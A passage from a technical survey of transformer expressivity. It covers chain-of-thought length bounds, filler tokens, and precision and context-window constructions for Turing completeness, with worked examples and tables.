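Without the connection around cross-attention, the feed-forward network receives only an average of the encoder's values. Under hard attention, that average depends only on which set of positions ties for the highest score. An input with n positions has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of positions, so the network can receive at most that many different vectors, however long the decoder runs. If the input is a single symbol, the network receives the same vector at every step.

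Bhattamishra and colleagues tested this by giving small trained transformers a number from 0 to 100 and asking for the next five numbers. They also tested copying and translation. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale up to 100.

| Task | Full transformer | Without the residual connection around cross-attention | Without the one around decoder self-attention |
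|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| Copying | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| German to English | 32.9 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| English to Vietnamese | 28.8 | 21.8 | 27.2 |

For the input 42, the network without the connection around cross-attention answered 27 five times. Copying doesn't require the state from the previous step, because the position alone determines the next word, and the score hardly changed. Translation falls between these two cases, since a network can do fairly well by mapping words one at a time.

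The decoder doesn't need self-attention in this proof because its outputs carry the tape. The simulated recurrent network keeps its stacks in the digits of h, which the decoder passes from one output to the next with unlimited precision. A language model instead passes on a token from a finite vocabulary, which can't encode h. In the constructions of Pérez and colleagues and of Merrill and Sabharwal, each output is such a token, and the network needs self-attention to read the log.

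## Chain of thought as added serial depth

A transformer that simulates a Turing machine generates one token for each machine step. The number of tokens it may generate therefore limits what it can compute, much as time and memory limit a computer.

Let f be the function that maps a text to its next token. Merrill and Sabharwal define k steps of generation by

f⁰(x) = x,

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

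where the dot joins a token to the end of a text. CoT(t(n)) is the class of languages that some transformer recognises by generating t(n) tokens after an input of n symbols, where the last token is 1 if it accepts.

### The path through the layers

Take a transformer with three layers. The vector that layer 2 computes at some position depends on the layer-1 vectors at that position and earlier ones. Attention can reach far back in the text, but each time it does so it also moves up one layer. A path through a single pass therefore has at most three steps, however long the text is. Generating a token leads from the top layer back to the bottom:

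input → layers 1, 2, 3 → first token → layers 1, 2, 3 → second token → layers 1, 2, 3 → answer

If a three-layer model writes two tokens before the answer, the longest path goes through nine layers. With L layers and k tokens, it goes through (k + 1)L layers. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer has a longest path of 60,060 layers, compared with 60 if it answers immediately.

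Much of the information in the top layer's vector is lost when the model converts it to a token and feeds that token back into the bottom layer. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17. Later positions can still attend to the earlier vectors, but a vector from layer 2 can only enter a later position's computation at layer 3, so a result that first appears in the top layer can reach the bottom layer only as a token.

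This bottleneck makes chains longer but doesn't rule out any computation. Five cups can be ordered in 120 ways, so one token can encode their order. The model has to spread a larger intermediate result, such as a hundred-digit number, over several tokens.

### Bounds on time and memory

Merrill and Sabharwal relate the number of tokens to the time and memory of a Turing machine. TIME(t) is the class of problems that a machine with several tapes can solve in a number of steps proportional to t, and SPACE(s) is the class it can solve with a number of tape squares proportional to s. They prove that

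TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

and that, up to logarithmic factors,

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

The first inclusion follows from the tape simulation with the layer-norm hash, so it depends on that construction's assumptions of average-hard attention, strict masking and projected pre-norm. The two upper bounds hold even without these assumptions, as long as precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the text.

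To prove the memory bound, Merrill and Sabharwal describe a program that runs the transformer but stores only the generated tokens. A single pass is in TC0, so the program can compute the next token with logarithmic working memory. It then adds the token to its list, erases the working memory and repeats. The program doesn't need to store the vectors from earlier passes because it can recompute them from the tokens. Storing them makes a real model faster but doesn't let it retain any more information.

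For the time bound, the program stores the keys and values instead. It runs n + t(n) passes, each over at most n + t(n) key-value pairs. For 1,000 input symbols and 9,000 generated tokens, it processes at most 100 million pairs in total. The logarithmic factors come from the arithmetic for each pair, which involves numbers of logarithmic length.

Since t tokens can simulate t machine steps, any better memory bound for chains would also apply to Turing machines. When Merrill and Sabharwal published their proof, a better bound seemed unlikely. The best general result was from 1977, when Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant proved that any problem a Turing machine solves in t steps can also be solved with about t/log t memory. In 2025, Ryan Williams lowered this to about √(t log t) in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*. A memory bound for chains would now have to be lower than that to give a new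 theorem about Turing machines.

### From logarithmic to polynomial chains

A chain of logarithmic length adds almost no computational power. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains this by trying all possible chains at once. Suppose the tokens are bits and the model writes ten of them for an input of 1,024 symbols. There are only 1,024 possible chains, and a circuit can check in parallel, for each one, whether the transformer would generate each token from the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes all the checks, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. A larger vocabulary gives more chains, but their number is still polynomial in the input length.

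So if a single pass is in TC0, a chain of logarithmic length is too. Li and colleagues prove this for fixed-point numbers of logarithmic precision, and show that such chains are in AC0 when precision is constant. Merrill and Sabharwal had only placed such chains in L, which left open whether the chains could solve L-complete problems such as undirected connectivity. The parallel check shows that they can't unless TC0 equals L.

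With a chain of thought that grows linearly with the input, a transformer can recognise every regular language. It simulates a finite automaton by generating the automaton's state after each of the n input symbols, then one more token to accept or reject, for a total of n + 1 tokens. One example is tracking the order of five cups through n rearrangements, which a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do in one pass unless TC0 equals NC1.

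The upper bounds also imply that any language recognised with chains of linear length can be decided in linear memory, so it is context-sensitive. It can also be decided in roughly quadratic time. No algorithm that fast is known for context-free languages in general, and the best known one takes about as long as multiplying two n-by-n matrices. If no faster algorithm exists that runs in roughly quadratic time, some context-free languages need chains longer than linear.

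A chain of thought of quadratic length can solve directed connectivity, because a Turing machine can run depth-first search in quadratic time. The search takes only linear time on a machine that can jump to any memory cell, but a Turing machine has to move its head to each cell it needs.

If the number of tokens can be any polynomial in the input length n, the upper and lower bounds give the same class of problems. A problem that takes n³ machine steps needs about n³ tokens, and a Turing machine can simulate n³ tokens in about n⁶ steps, which is still polynomial. Transformers with polynomially long chains of thought therefore solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class, but they add that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

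| Generated tokens | Enough for | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | No known problem beyond a single pass | TC0 |
| About n | All regular languages and all linear-time problems | Linear memory and roughly n² time |
| About n² | Directed connectivity | n² memory and roughly n⁴ time |
| Any polynomial | All of P | P |

### One gate per token

Li and colleagues get a similar result using circuits instead of Turing machines. Their transformers have constant precision and an embedding (the vector at each position) whose length grows like log n. By generating T tokens, such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T two-input gates can.

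The positional encodings contain the circuit, with each one giving the type of the next gate and the two earlier positions that supply its inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the feed-forward network applies the gate, and the result becomes the next token. At constant precision, small enough softmax weights round to exactly 0, so attention can fetch one value without mixing in the others.

For example, a circuit with four gates can decide whether exactly one of two input bits is 1. The inputs are at positions 1 and 2, and the gates follow:

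- Gate 3 is the OR of positions 1 and 2.
- Gate 4 is the AND of positions 1 and 2.
- Gate 5 is the NOT of position 4.
- Gate 6 is the AND of positions 3 and 5.

On the input 1 0, the transformer generates these tokens:

| Current position | Next gate, according to the positional encoding | Values fetched | Token generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | OR of 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 3 | AND of 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
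| 4 | NOT of 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | AND of 3 and 5 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The finished text is 1 0 1 0 1 1, and its last token is the answer. The circuit has a depth of three because gates 3 and 4 don't depend on each other. The chain still needs four tokens, since it has one token per gate.

The embedding has to grow because position numbers get longer. With a million positions, each number takes 20 bits. An encoding that holds its own position, the positions of two inputs and the type of gate needs about 63 bits. Each bit can have its own entry in the vector, so the entries don't need more precision.

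This theorem gives a separate network for each input length, because circuits for different lengths may have nothing in common. Chains of polynomial length can therefore decide every language in P/poly, including some undecidable ones. If a polynomial-time program can generate the circuits, it can also generate the positional encodings, and the class shrinks to P. Simulating a machine through circuits also takes some extra tokens, because the standard translation turns t machine steps into about t log t gates, while Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses only t tokens.

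The constant-precision result separates transformers that use a chain of thought from those that don't, and it doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture. Without a chain, a constant-precision transformer can only recognise languages in AC0, even if the computer rounds after every addition, as real hardware does. To prove this, Li and colleagues treat the running sum as a finite automaton. If one running sum is at least as large as another, it remains so after the same term is added to both. Adding the same number repeatedly therefore can't make the sum alternate between two values, so the automaton can't track whether a count is odd or even. Parity is not in AC0, but a linear number of gates can compute it, so a transformer with a chain of linear length can too.

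A wider transformer can compute more per token. If the embedding size can grow polynomially and the precision logarithmically, a transformer that generates T tokens is equivalent to a circuit of about T + 1 gates, each of which can compute any function in TC0. When T = 0, this is the TC0 limit for a single pass. Li and colleagues prove that these transformers and circuits solve the same problems, up to constant factors in T.

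### Arithmetic and dynamic programming

Simulating circuits and Turing machines gives general results, but the resulting chains look nothing like the steps a person would write down. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied chains that resemble those steps in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. Merrill and Sabharwal credit them with showing that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one.

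Evaluating an arithmetic expression is hard in a single pass because it includes evaluating logical formulas. With 1 as true and 0 as false, x · y is AND and 1 − x is NOT. Evaluating logical formulas is NC1-complete, as is the five-cup problem, so the same limit applies.

With a chain, the transformer can rewrite the expression one operation at a time. Modulo 7, for instance:

(3 + 5) × (2 − 6) → 1 × (2 − 6) → 1 × 3 → 3

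Every symbol in a new line is either a copy from the line before or the result of one operation, so each token takes little work. The copying makes the chain long. An expression with 100 operations needs 100 more lines, which contain 10,000 symbols in total, not counting brackets.

Feng and colleagues apply the same idea to dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem by filling in a table of smaller ones. One example is the edit distance between two words, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other, then

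D(i, j) = min(D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c),

where c is 0 if the two newest letters are equal and 1 otherwise. To write the next entry, the transformer fetches three earlier entries and two letters, then takes a minimum.

Two words of 100 letters give a table of 10,000 entries. The entries on each diagonal (same i + j) don't depend on each other, so a parallel computer could fill the table in 199 rounds, one per diagonal. A chain that writes one entry at a time needs 10,000 steps. Generating tokens adds serial depth, but this chain uses most of it for work that could have been done in parallel.

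### How long a chain has to be

All the constructions so far show that chains of a given length are enough. Proving that no shorter chain works is harder, because the proof has to cover every possible way of using the tokens. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives such proofs for transformers whose attention heads each copy from a single position. The table ignores constant factors.

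| Problem | Tokens needed | Shortest known chain |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N, writing the parity after each bit |
| Middle bit of the product of two N-bit numbers | N | N log N, using the Fourier transform |
| Median of N numbers | N | N, listing the lower half in order |
| Directed connectivity with E edges and V points | E log V | E log V, using breadth-first search |

In the last row, E log V is the length of the input when each point is labelled with a binary number. Multiplying by the method taught in school would take about N² tokens.

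Each head copies from only one position, but the symbol it copies can depend on all the bits, because the whole input determines which position that is. For example, a single head can compute the AND of N bits in one pass by attending to a 0 if there is one. So the fact that parity depends on every bit does not by itself show that it needs a linear chain.

Amiri and colleagues get around this by fixing part of the input. They show that fixing a small fraction of the bits can make every vector depend on at most c of the remaining bits, where c is the same for all input lengths. Fixing another c bits for each head in each layer then completely determines a generated token.

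Suppose that c is 10 and the network has two layers with two heads each, so determining one token of the chain requires fixing 40 input bits. If the input has 10,000 bits and 9,000 are free after the first stage, fixing 8,000 more determines a chain of 200 tokens and therefore the answer. The remaining 1,000 bits can then change without affecting the answer. But changing any one of them changes the parity of the input, so the network cannot compute parity with a chain of this length.

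It follows that a transformer of this kind needs no chain of thought to recognize a regular language in AC0, but needs one of at least linear length for any other regular language. No regular language requires a chain of intermediate length, such as √n.

These bounds apply even to families with a different network for every input length, but they depend on the type of attention. Softmax attention can compute parity in a single pass, so in principle it needs no chain for this task. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether networks with another type of attention can learn to use chains of less than linear length in practice.

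Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, get linear lower bounds by limiting the flow of information instead. Their model splits the text in two at an arbitrary point. For each new token, only two things can cross the split: a fixed number of bits summarizing the first part, which can't depend on the second part, and a fixed number of tokens from the first part, chosen based on the second part.

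Parity is easy in this model because one bit is enough to summarise the first part, while majority is hard because the answer also depends on how many ones the first part contains. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that majority needs a chain of thought whose length grows linearly with the input. The same is true of directed connectivity and of finding two numbers in a list whose sum with the last number is zero modulo a given number.

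Their proof uses the fact that a summary of, say, ten bits has only 1,024 possible values. Among 1,025 different first parts, two must have the same summary. Tomlinson and colleagues construct first parts for which the selected tokens also agree at every step. The model then generates the same chain and the same answer in both cases, although the correct answers differ.

The result for majority assumes that the summary stays the same size as the input grows. A 20-bit summary could hold a count up to a million, so majority would need no chain for inputs up to that length. Tomlinson and colleagues also tested current models and found that the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used on the three problems grew about linearly with input length. This is consistent with their theoretical model, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 couldn't solve the problems with shorter chains.

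Some problems that need a chain of thought don't need one that grows in proportion to the input. For example, if each entry in a list points to another entry, the number of tokens needed to follow ten pointers depends on the number of steps, not on the length of the list.

Some problems need much longer chains. For any exponent a, there are problems that cannot be solved with fewer than about nᵃ tokens, because otherwise running the transformer would solve them faster than any Turing machine can. The same reasoning shows that NP-hard problems have no polynomial chains unless P equals NP. But it gives no useful lower bound for familiar problems in P, since there are almost no proofs that such problems take much more than linear time.

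### Filler tokens

Suppose a model generates as many tokens as before, but they are all dots. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) call these filler tokens in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. The model still computes new vectors at every dot, and later positions can attend to them. However, each token fed back to the bottom layer is known in advance, so it carries no intermediate result. The dots could all be part of the input, and one pass would process them in parallel.

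Adding polynomially many filler tokens keeps the text polynomially long, so the TC0 limit for a single pass still holds. In a model with 60 layers, a thousand filler dots add a thousand positions where vectors can be stored and processed, but the longest path that can carry information still has 60 layers.

More places can still help with a problem that splits into many independent parts. Pfau and colleagues use a version of the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero when each digit position is summed modulo 10. The list 01, 10, 73 and 27 has such a triple, because 10, 73 and 27 add up to 00. A list of 12 strings has 220 triples, which can be checked independently, but only 66 pairs.

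With one dot for each pair, the first layer computes each pair's sum at its dot. The second layer checks whether some third string cancels that sum. The final position then attends to all the dots and checks whether any of them succeeded. In general, a problem about all combinations of k items from a list of n can use nᵏ dots, one for each combination. Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to solve 3SUM with dots, though this took special supervision.

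The dots can replace a chain of thought only if its steps don't depend on earlier results. A list of all pair sums meets this condition, since each sum is computed directly from the input. But if a chain first finds the triples whose first digits cancel and then decides which second digits to check, the later steps depend on the earlier ones. Pfau and colleagues call such steps instance-adaptive, and most human reasoning contains them.

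Even for parallelizable problems, a model can need far more filler tokens, such as dots, than chain-of-thought tokens. Amiri and colleagues show that if each attention head copies from a single position, computing parity with filler tokens requires more than any polynomial number of tokens. A chain of thought that writes down intermediate parities needs only N tokens.

Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which early language models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler such as dots than when they answered directly. More recent models do benefit somewhat. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1% on a task that requires recalling two facts and adding them. Another kind of filler, counting tokens, raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler helped only when it came after the question, because the causal mask prevents tokens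 before the question from attending to it.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns the TC0 limit into a limit on accuracy. If a model's finished chain is replaced with filler, the model can't be right more often than the best constant-depth circuit. One of the paper's tasks is to compose a list of rearrangements of five cups, using only the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. For long lists, the paper puts the limit at about 1/60, the same as guessing. At logarithmic precision, this limit has to depend on a conjecture, because if TC0 equalled NC1, a constant-depth circuit could solve the task perfectly.

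He and colleagues trained small transformers to write down the arrangement after every step, and the models solved lists of up to 128 rearrangements perfectly. When filler replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, in line with guessing. Qwen3-32B, an open language model, composed four rearrangements correctly 62% of the time with its full chain and at most 3% with filler.

A lack of serial depth can't explain the failures on short lists. Composing four rearrangements in pairs takes only two rounds, and four-layer networks that He and colleagues trained to answer without a chain could compose about 30. A model that has learned to work through a chain may never have learned the parallel method that its layers allow.

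## What must grow with the input: precision, context or the network

A long chain of thought is useful only if the model can still read what it wrote earlier. Suppose a language model with fixed weights always picks the highest-scoring token from a vocabulary of V tokens, and each choice depends only on the last w tokens. Once this window is full, it can hold at most V^w different sequences, and each sequence determines the next. Like any deterministic system with bounded memory, the model therefore either stops or enters a cycle within V^w further tokens.

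With two tokens and a window of three, the limit is eight. With 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, it is 10 to the power 5,000,000, so in practice nobody will see the cycle. A more immediate problem with a fixed window is that the answer can't depend on the input's first token if the input is longer than the window.

If attention in each layer has a window of w positions, the model can still draw on more than w tokens, because each layer after the first reads vectors that already contain information from further back. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) gives the total reach of L layers as L(w − 1) + 1 positions, which is 245,701 for 60 layers and a window of 4,096. The counting argument then applies to this total reach instead of w.

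The same counting argument applies to a looped transformer. If it has n positions with d coordinates of p bits each, its state takes ndp bits, so it has at most 2^(ndp) configurations. For 1,000 positions with 512 coordinates of 16 bits, the state takes 8,192,000 bits, too few to hold a tape of ten million binary symbols. If d and p stay fixed, the memory grows only in proportion to the input, and some computable problems need more memory than that. To be Turing complete, the transformer needs more bits per number, more coordinates or extra positions.

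### What grows in each proof

The recurrent constructions increase precision as the input grows, while the first transformer constructions mostly lengthen the context. Two recent proofs use other combinations. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps the learned weights and the precision fixed and lengthens only the context window. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses ordinary softmax attention and very low precision, but makes the network slightly larger for longer computations.

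In the table, t is the number of steps the simulated machine takes and s is the number of tape cells it uses, both at least as large as the input length. The entries leave out constant factors.

| Construction | Bits per number | Size of the network | Context window | Updates or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag, recurrent network | s | Fixed | None | t |
| Pérez and colleagues | log t | Fixed | t | t |
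| Merrill and Sabharwal | log t | Fixed | t | t |
| Li, Liu and colleagues, one gate per token | Fixed | Width log t, with the circuit in the positional encodings | t log t | t log t |
| Li and Wang | Fixed | Fixed | s | t · s |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, full history | log log t | Depth and width log t | t | t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | log log s | Depth and width log s | s | t |

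No row has a fixed entry in all of the first three columns. The rows differ in whether the context grows with time or with memory. A machine can run for a very long time on a short tape. For example, a machine with 50 cells of tape can count through every 50-digit binary number, which takes about 10¹⁵ steps. A model that keeps the whole history would need a context window of about that length to simulate it.

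### The context window as a queue

Li and Wang's context window grows only with the memory a computation uses, because their transformer simulates a Post machine. A Post machine has a finite set of states and a queue. At each step it removes the symbol at the front of the queue and, depending on that symbol and its current state, adds a symbol at the rear and enters a new state. A sliding context window also acts as a queue, because the oldest token drops out whenever a new one is added.

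To simulate a Turing machine, the queue passes the whole tape through the machine again and again. Moving the head right is easy, since the next cell is the next symbol to arrive. To move the head left, the machine has to mark a cell that has already gone by. One solution is to copy the tape one symbol late, so that the state always holds the latest cell and the machine can still mark it.

Suppose the tape contains #, a, b, c and d, where # stands for the end of the tape, and the head is on c. The rule is to replace c with C and move left. A prime marks the head's position. The state holds # and the queue holds the other four cells:

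| Window, oldest token first | Symbol held in the state | Symbol read | Symbol appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c′ d | # | a | # |
| b c′ d # | a | b | a |
| c′ d # a | b | c′ | b′ |
| d # a b′ | C | d | C |
| # a b′ C | d | # | d |
| a b′ C d | # | | |

In the first two steps, the machine only copies. In the third, it reads the marked c, applies the rule, marks and appends the b it was holding, and holds C instead. Two more copying steps complete the round. The queue is then back in its original order, with C in place of c and the head on b. If the rule had moved the head right, the machine would have appended b without a mark, held C and marked the next symbol to arrive.

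The transformer needs only one layer with one attention head. Each token contains a symbol and a state. The next token depends on the state in the newest token in the window and the symbol in the oldest, which is always s − 1 places back (three in the example). Li and Wang's positional encoding adds 2 to one coordinate of the oldest token, 1 to the same coordinate of the newest and 0 to that of every other token. This coordinate alone determines the attention score, so hard attention picks the oldest token. The feed-forward network looks up the machine's rule.

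If the input is shorter than s, the window first has to fill up. Until a token is s − 1 places back, the newest token has the highest score, so attention returns a 1 in the special coordinate instead of a 2. In that case, the feed-forward network appends a blank.

The weights and their precision stay the same for any s. Softmax attention can also replace hard attention, under some conditions on the arithmetic. Zhou and Lu give the right token a score of 256 and all the others a score of 0. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, e^(−256) rounds to exactly 0, so the other tokens get no weight however many there are. This works only if the software subtracts the highest score before it computes the exponentials and adds no small constant to their sum.

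### Window length equals memory

Let WINDOW[s(n)] be the class of problems that transformers with a fixed number of bits can solve with a window proportional to s(n). Li and Wang prove that

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

whenever s(n) is at least n. The queue simulation gives one direction. The other follows from the same argument as the memory bound for chains of thought, except that the Turing machine stores only the last s(n) tokens. With a polynomial window, these transformers therefore solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial memory. One of the hardest problems in this class is whether a given Sokoban puzzle, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, has a solution.

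The simulation is slow because the tape may have to go round once for every machine step. A million steps on a tape of a million cells can take about 10¹² tokens. In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang (2025) reduce the number of tokens by using many queues. They split each tape into two stacks, as in the recurrent constructions, and store each stack in several levels of queues, with each level longer than the one before by the same factor. The top of the stack is in the shortest queues, which go round quickly. When a level fills up or runs empty, it exchanges a large batch of symbols with the next level. Exchanges at deeper levels take longer but are rarer by about the same factor.

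If the machine has k tapes and the transformer has K attention heads in total across its layers, each machine step takes about

s^(6k/K)

tokens. For two tapes, 36 heads and a million cells, that is the cube root of a million, or 100 tokens instead of a million, leaving out constant factors. Each head looks back a fixed distance, and here the distances are about 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 tokens. Li and Wang note that with 6,000 heads, a realistic number for a large model, the distances would grow by a factor of only two from one level to the next.

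Both constructions have to fix the window length before the computation starts, and the positional encoding depends on it. No program can calculate a sufficient length for every Turing machine and input. If one could, we could decide whether any machine halts by running the machine until it stopped, repeated a configuration or exceeded the memory that length allows.

Li, Mao and Teng (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding*, don't fix the window's length in advance. Each generated token carries an extra bit that determines whether the window slides or grows by one position. Their transformer has no positional encoding, so it can't look up the oldest token. It identifies the token that has just left the window using only whether the window contains an odd or even number of each symbol. If the window aab becomes abb, for example, the count of a's changes from even to odd and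 the count of b's from odd to even. The new b explains the second change, so the token that left must have been an a. If no parity changes, the token that left was the same as the new one. The number of learned parameters stays fixed, but finding the parities requires precision that grows logarithmically.

### Erasing and summarising the history

If a polynomial window has to hold a model's entire history, the model can generate only polynomially many tokens and can't solve anything outside P. A sliding window of the same length can go through exponentially many contents before it repeats one, which is why it can solve every problem in PSPACE. Zhou and Lu credit the limit on full histories to Yang and colleagues, whose 2025 method PENCIL lets a model erase intermediate steps once it has used them. The model can then simulate a machine with a context proportional to the machine's memory, while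 the number of generated tokens stays proportional to the machine's running time.

Brösamle and Eckstein study a related scheme, summarised chain of thought. The model generates text, then writes a summary between two special markers. The surrounding program discards everything except the summary, and the model continues from it. In their construction, a summary contains the simulated machine's state, tape contents and head positions. Between summaries, the model writes one token per machine step, as in the log constructions, and writes out the head positions at intervals.

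How often the model writes a summary affects both the context it needs and the number of tokens it generates. Suppose a machine runs for a million steps on 100 cells, and a summary takes 100 tokens. If the model writes a summary after every step, it generates about 100 million tokens. If it writes one after every 100,000 steps, the context has to hold 100,000 tokens. With a summary after every 100 steps, the context needs only about 300 tokens (the old summary, 100 steps and the new summary), and the model generates about two million tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein use this proportion, matching the number of steps between summaries to the summary's length.

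Their network can use low precision because every activation is −1, 0 or 1. Each binary digit of a position number takes up one coordinate, so the width grows with the logarithm of the context length. To read a tape cell, the network uses binary search to find the latest step that wrote to it, which takes one layer per digit. The attention scores come from vectors of −1, 0 and 1, so different scores stay well apart, whereas in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction the gaps shrink as the tape gets longer.

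Well-separated scores make it possible to replace hard attention with softmax. If the best score leads by at least β among n positions, the softmax weights differ from the hard-attention weights by at most

2n · e^(−β)

in total. For a million positions and β = 20, that is about 0.004. Multiplying the queries and keys by a moderate constant gives a large enough lead, and an extra feed-forward step then rounds any value within ¼ of −1, 0 or 1 back to it. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

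They also tested whether longer computations require more precision or a larger network, by training small transformers to solve Sudokus with a standard backtracking search. Six layers were enough when the model wrote summaries. Without summaries, a six-layer model trained on searches of up to 16,384 tokens did badly on the longer ones. Raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, but adding two layers fixed the problem. This result fits their theorem better than it fits the constructions in which precision grows, but it comes from only one task, and extra layers often make training easier for other reasons.

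Summaries also let a model reason for far longer than it did in training. A 12-layer model trained on searches of at most 4,096 tokens solved 92 of the 100 hardest Sudoku puzzles in the test set, which each took between one and nine million tokens. A Sudoku search needs about the same memory however long it runs, so each segment looked like those from training.

### One network or a family of networks

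Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most of these results are misinterpreted. A deployed model has fixed weights, fixed precision and a fixed maximum window. They say a proof that enlarges any of these for longer inputs describes a family of transformers, much like a family of circuits, and gives a bound on resources. They put Li and Wang's 2025 construction in this group because its window grows, and looped transformers because a longer input needs more positions.

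This standard is strict, since a Turing machine also needs more tape for longer computations, yet it counts as a single machine because its rule for using the tape never changes. In Li and Wang's construction, the learned weights don't change either, but the positional encoding has to pick out a different distance for each window length. One short formula gives the encoding for every length, so the construction meets a uniformity condition and answers can't be hidden in the network, though someone must still supply the length.

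In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask what a single transformer can do if only the length of the text changes. Their model uses softmax attention over the whole history and rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which many current language models use. RoPE rotates the queries and keys by angles that grow with position, so an attention score depends on the query, the key and the distance between their positions.

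Their first theorem concerns finite precision, where a transformer rounds every number to q decimal places. Suppose a Turing machine halts on the input x yᵐ z for every m, where yᵐ means m copies of the string y, and gives a different output for each m. Then no fixed transformer with this rounding can give the right output on all inputs, however long its chain of thought. Arithmetic is an example, because the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different values.

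The proof shows that the transformer eventually stops noticing extra copies of y. At finite precision, the rotation angles repeat. With two decimal places, 2π becomes 6.28, so angles that grow in steps of whole hundredths repeat after at most 628 positions. Qiao and colleagues compare a long input with one that has C more copies of y, where C is a period of the positional encoding. Many earlier tokens already have the same vectors and the same encodings as the added ones, so there are two cases for each attention head:

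- *The exponentials of the added tokens' scores round to 0.* These tokens then contribute nothing.
- *The exponentials are positive.* Each is at least 10^(−q), and more than 10^(2q) earlier tokens have the same value, so their sum exceeds 10^q. This arithmetic treats such a sum as infinite, and every attention weight becomes 0.

In either case, the head's output is the same for both inputs. The same argument applies to each subsequent layer and generated token, so the transformer gives the same answer to two sums with different values. The second case depends on how this arithmetic handles large sums, and other rounding rules would need a different argument.

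### The effect of changing one token

With unlimited precision, the encodings need not repeat, but softmax attention still spreads its weight over a growing text. Qiao and colleagues prove that if a transformer with L layers reads n tokens, changing one token other than the last changes the output scores by at most a constant times

ln^(L−1)(n) / n.

In a fixed transformer of this kind, attention scores stay within fixed bounds, so each of the first j tokens receives at most about 1/j of the weight at position j. After one layer, the changed token therefore shifts the vector at position j by at most about 1/j. In the second layer, position n also receives an average of all the earlier shifts. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is about ln n, this average is at most about ln(n)/n. Each further layer multiplies the bound by about ln n. Some transformers reach the bound, up to a constant factor.

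For two layers and a million tokens, the expression is about 0.000014. For 60 layers, the logarithms dominate at any practical length, and the expression stays below 1 only beyond about 10¹⁵⁰ tokens. The theorem describes a fixed network as its input grows without bound, but gives no useful limit for a deep model with a realistic context.

The bound matters if the best token has to lead by a fixed margin at every step, which Qiao and colleagues call confidence. For example, flipping one bit of a long input changes its parity, so the text generated for the two inputs must differ somewhere. Up to the first difference, the generated text is the same, and the scores for the next token are almost the same. The best token then differs between the two inputs, so it can't lead by a fixed margin in both cases. Therefore no fixed transformer of this kind can compute parity with a fixed margin on inputs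 of every length. The same limit applies to simulating any machine whose output changes, for infinitely many inputs, when few enough tokens change.

When no margin is required, the right token can win by a tiny lead. For this case, Qiao and colleagues prove that training has zero probability of producing a network that is right on every input if the training algorithm picks weights from a continuous range, so that no exact value has a positive probability, and the task allows only a limited number of different chains of thought. Pairs of nearly identical inputs with different answers require the difference between two output biases to lie in narrower and narrower intervals, and a random value almost surely falls outside some of them. But weights stored in a computer do not come from a continuous range, and a network that is not right on every input may make its first mistake on an input far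 too long for anyone to use.

### Why the results do not conflict

The theorems of Li and Wang and of Qiao and colleagues are about different systems:

| Assumption | Li and Wang | Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Positional encoding | Marks the token s(n) − 1 places back | RoPE, the same for all inputs |
| What attention can read | The last s(n) tokens | The entire text |
| Type of attention | Hard attention | Softmax |
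| Lead of the best token | 1 at every length | Must exceed a fixed margin in one theorem, may shrink in the others |

The positional encoding is the most important difference at finite precision. A queue machine has to read exactly one symbol at a distance that grows with its memory. With a repeating code, a head that looks far enough back gives the same positional signal to tokens at several distances, so it can't single out the front of the queue. Li and Wang's construction can, because its encoding changes with s(n). Zhou and Lu's version of the queue construction also uses softmax at a fixed precision, so softmax alone is not the obstacle.

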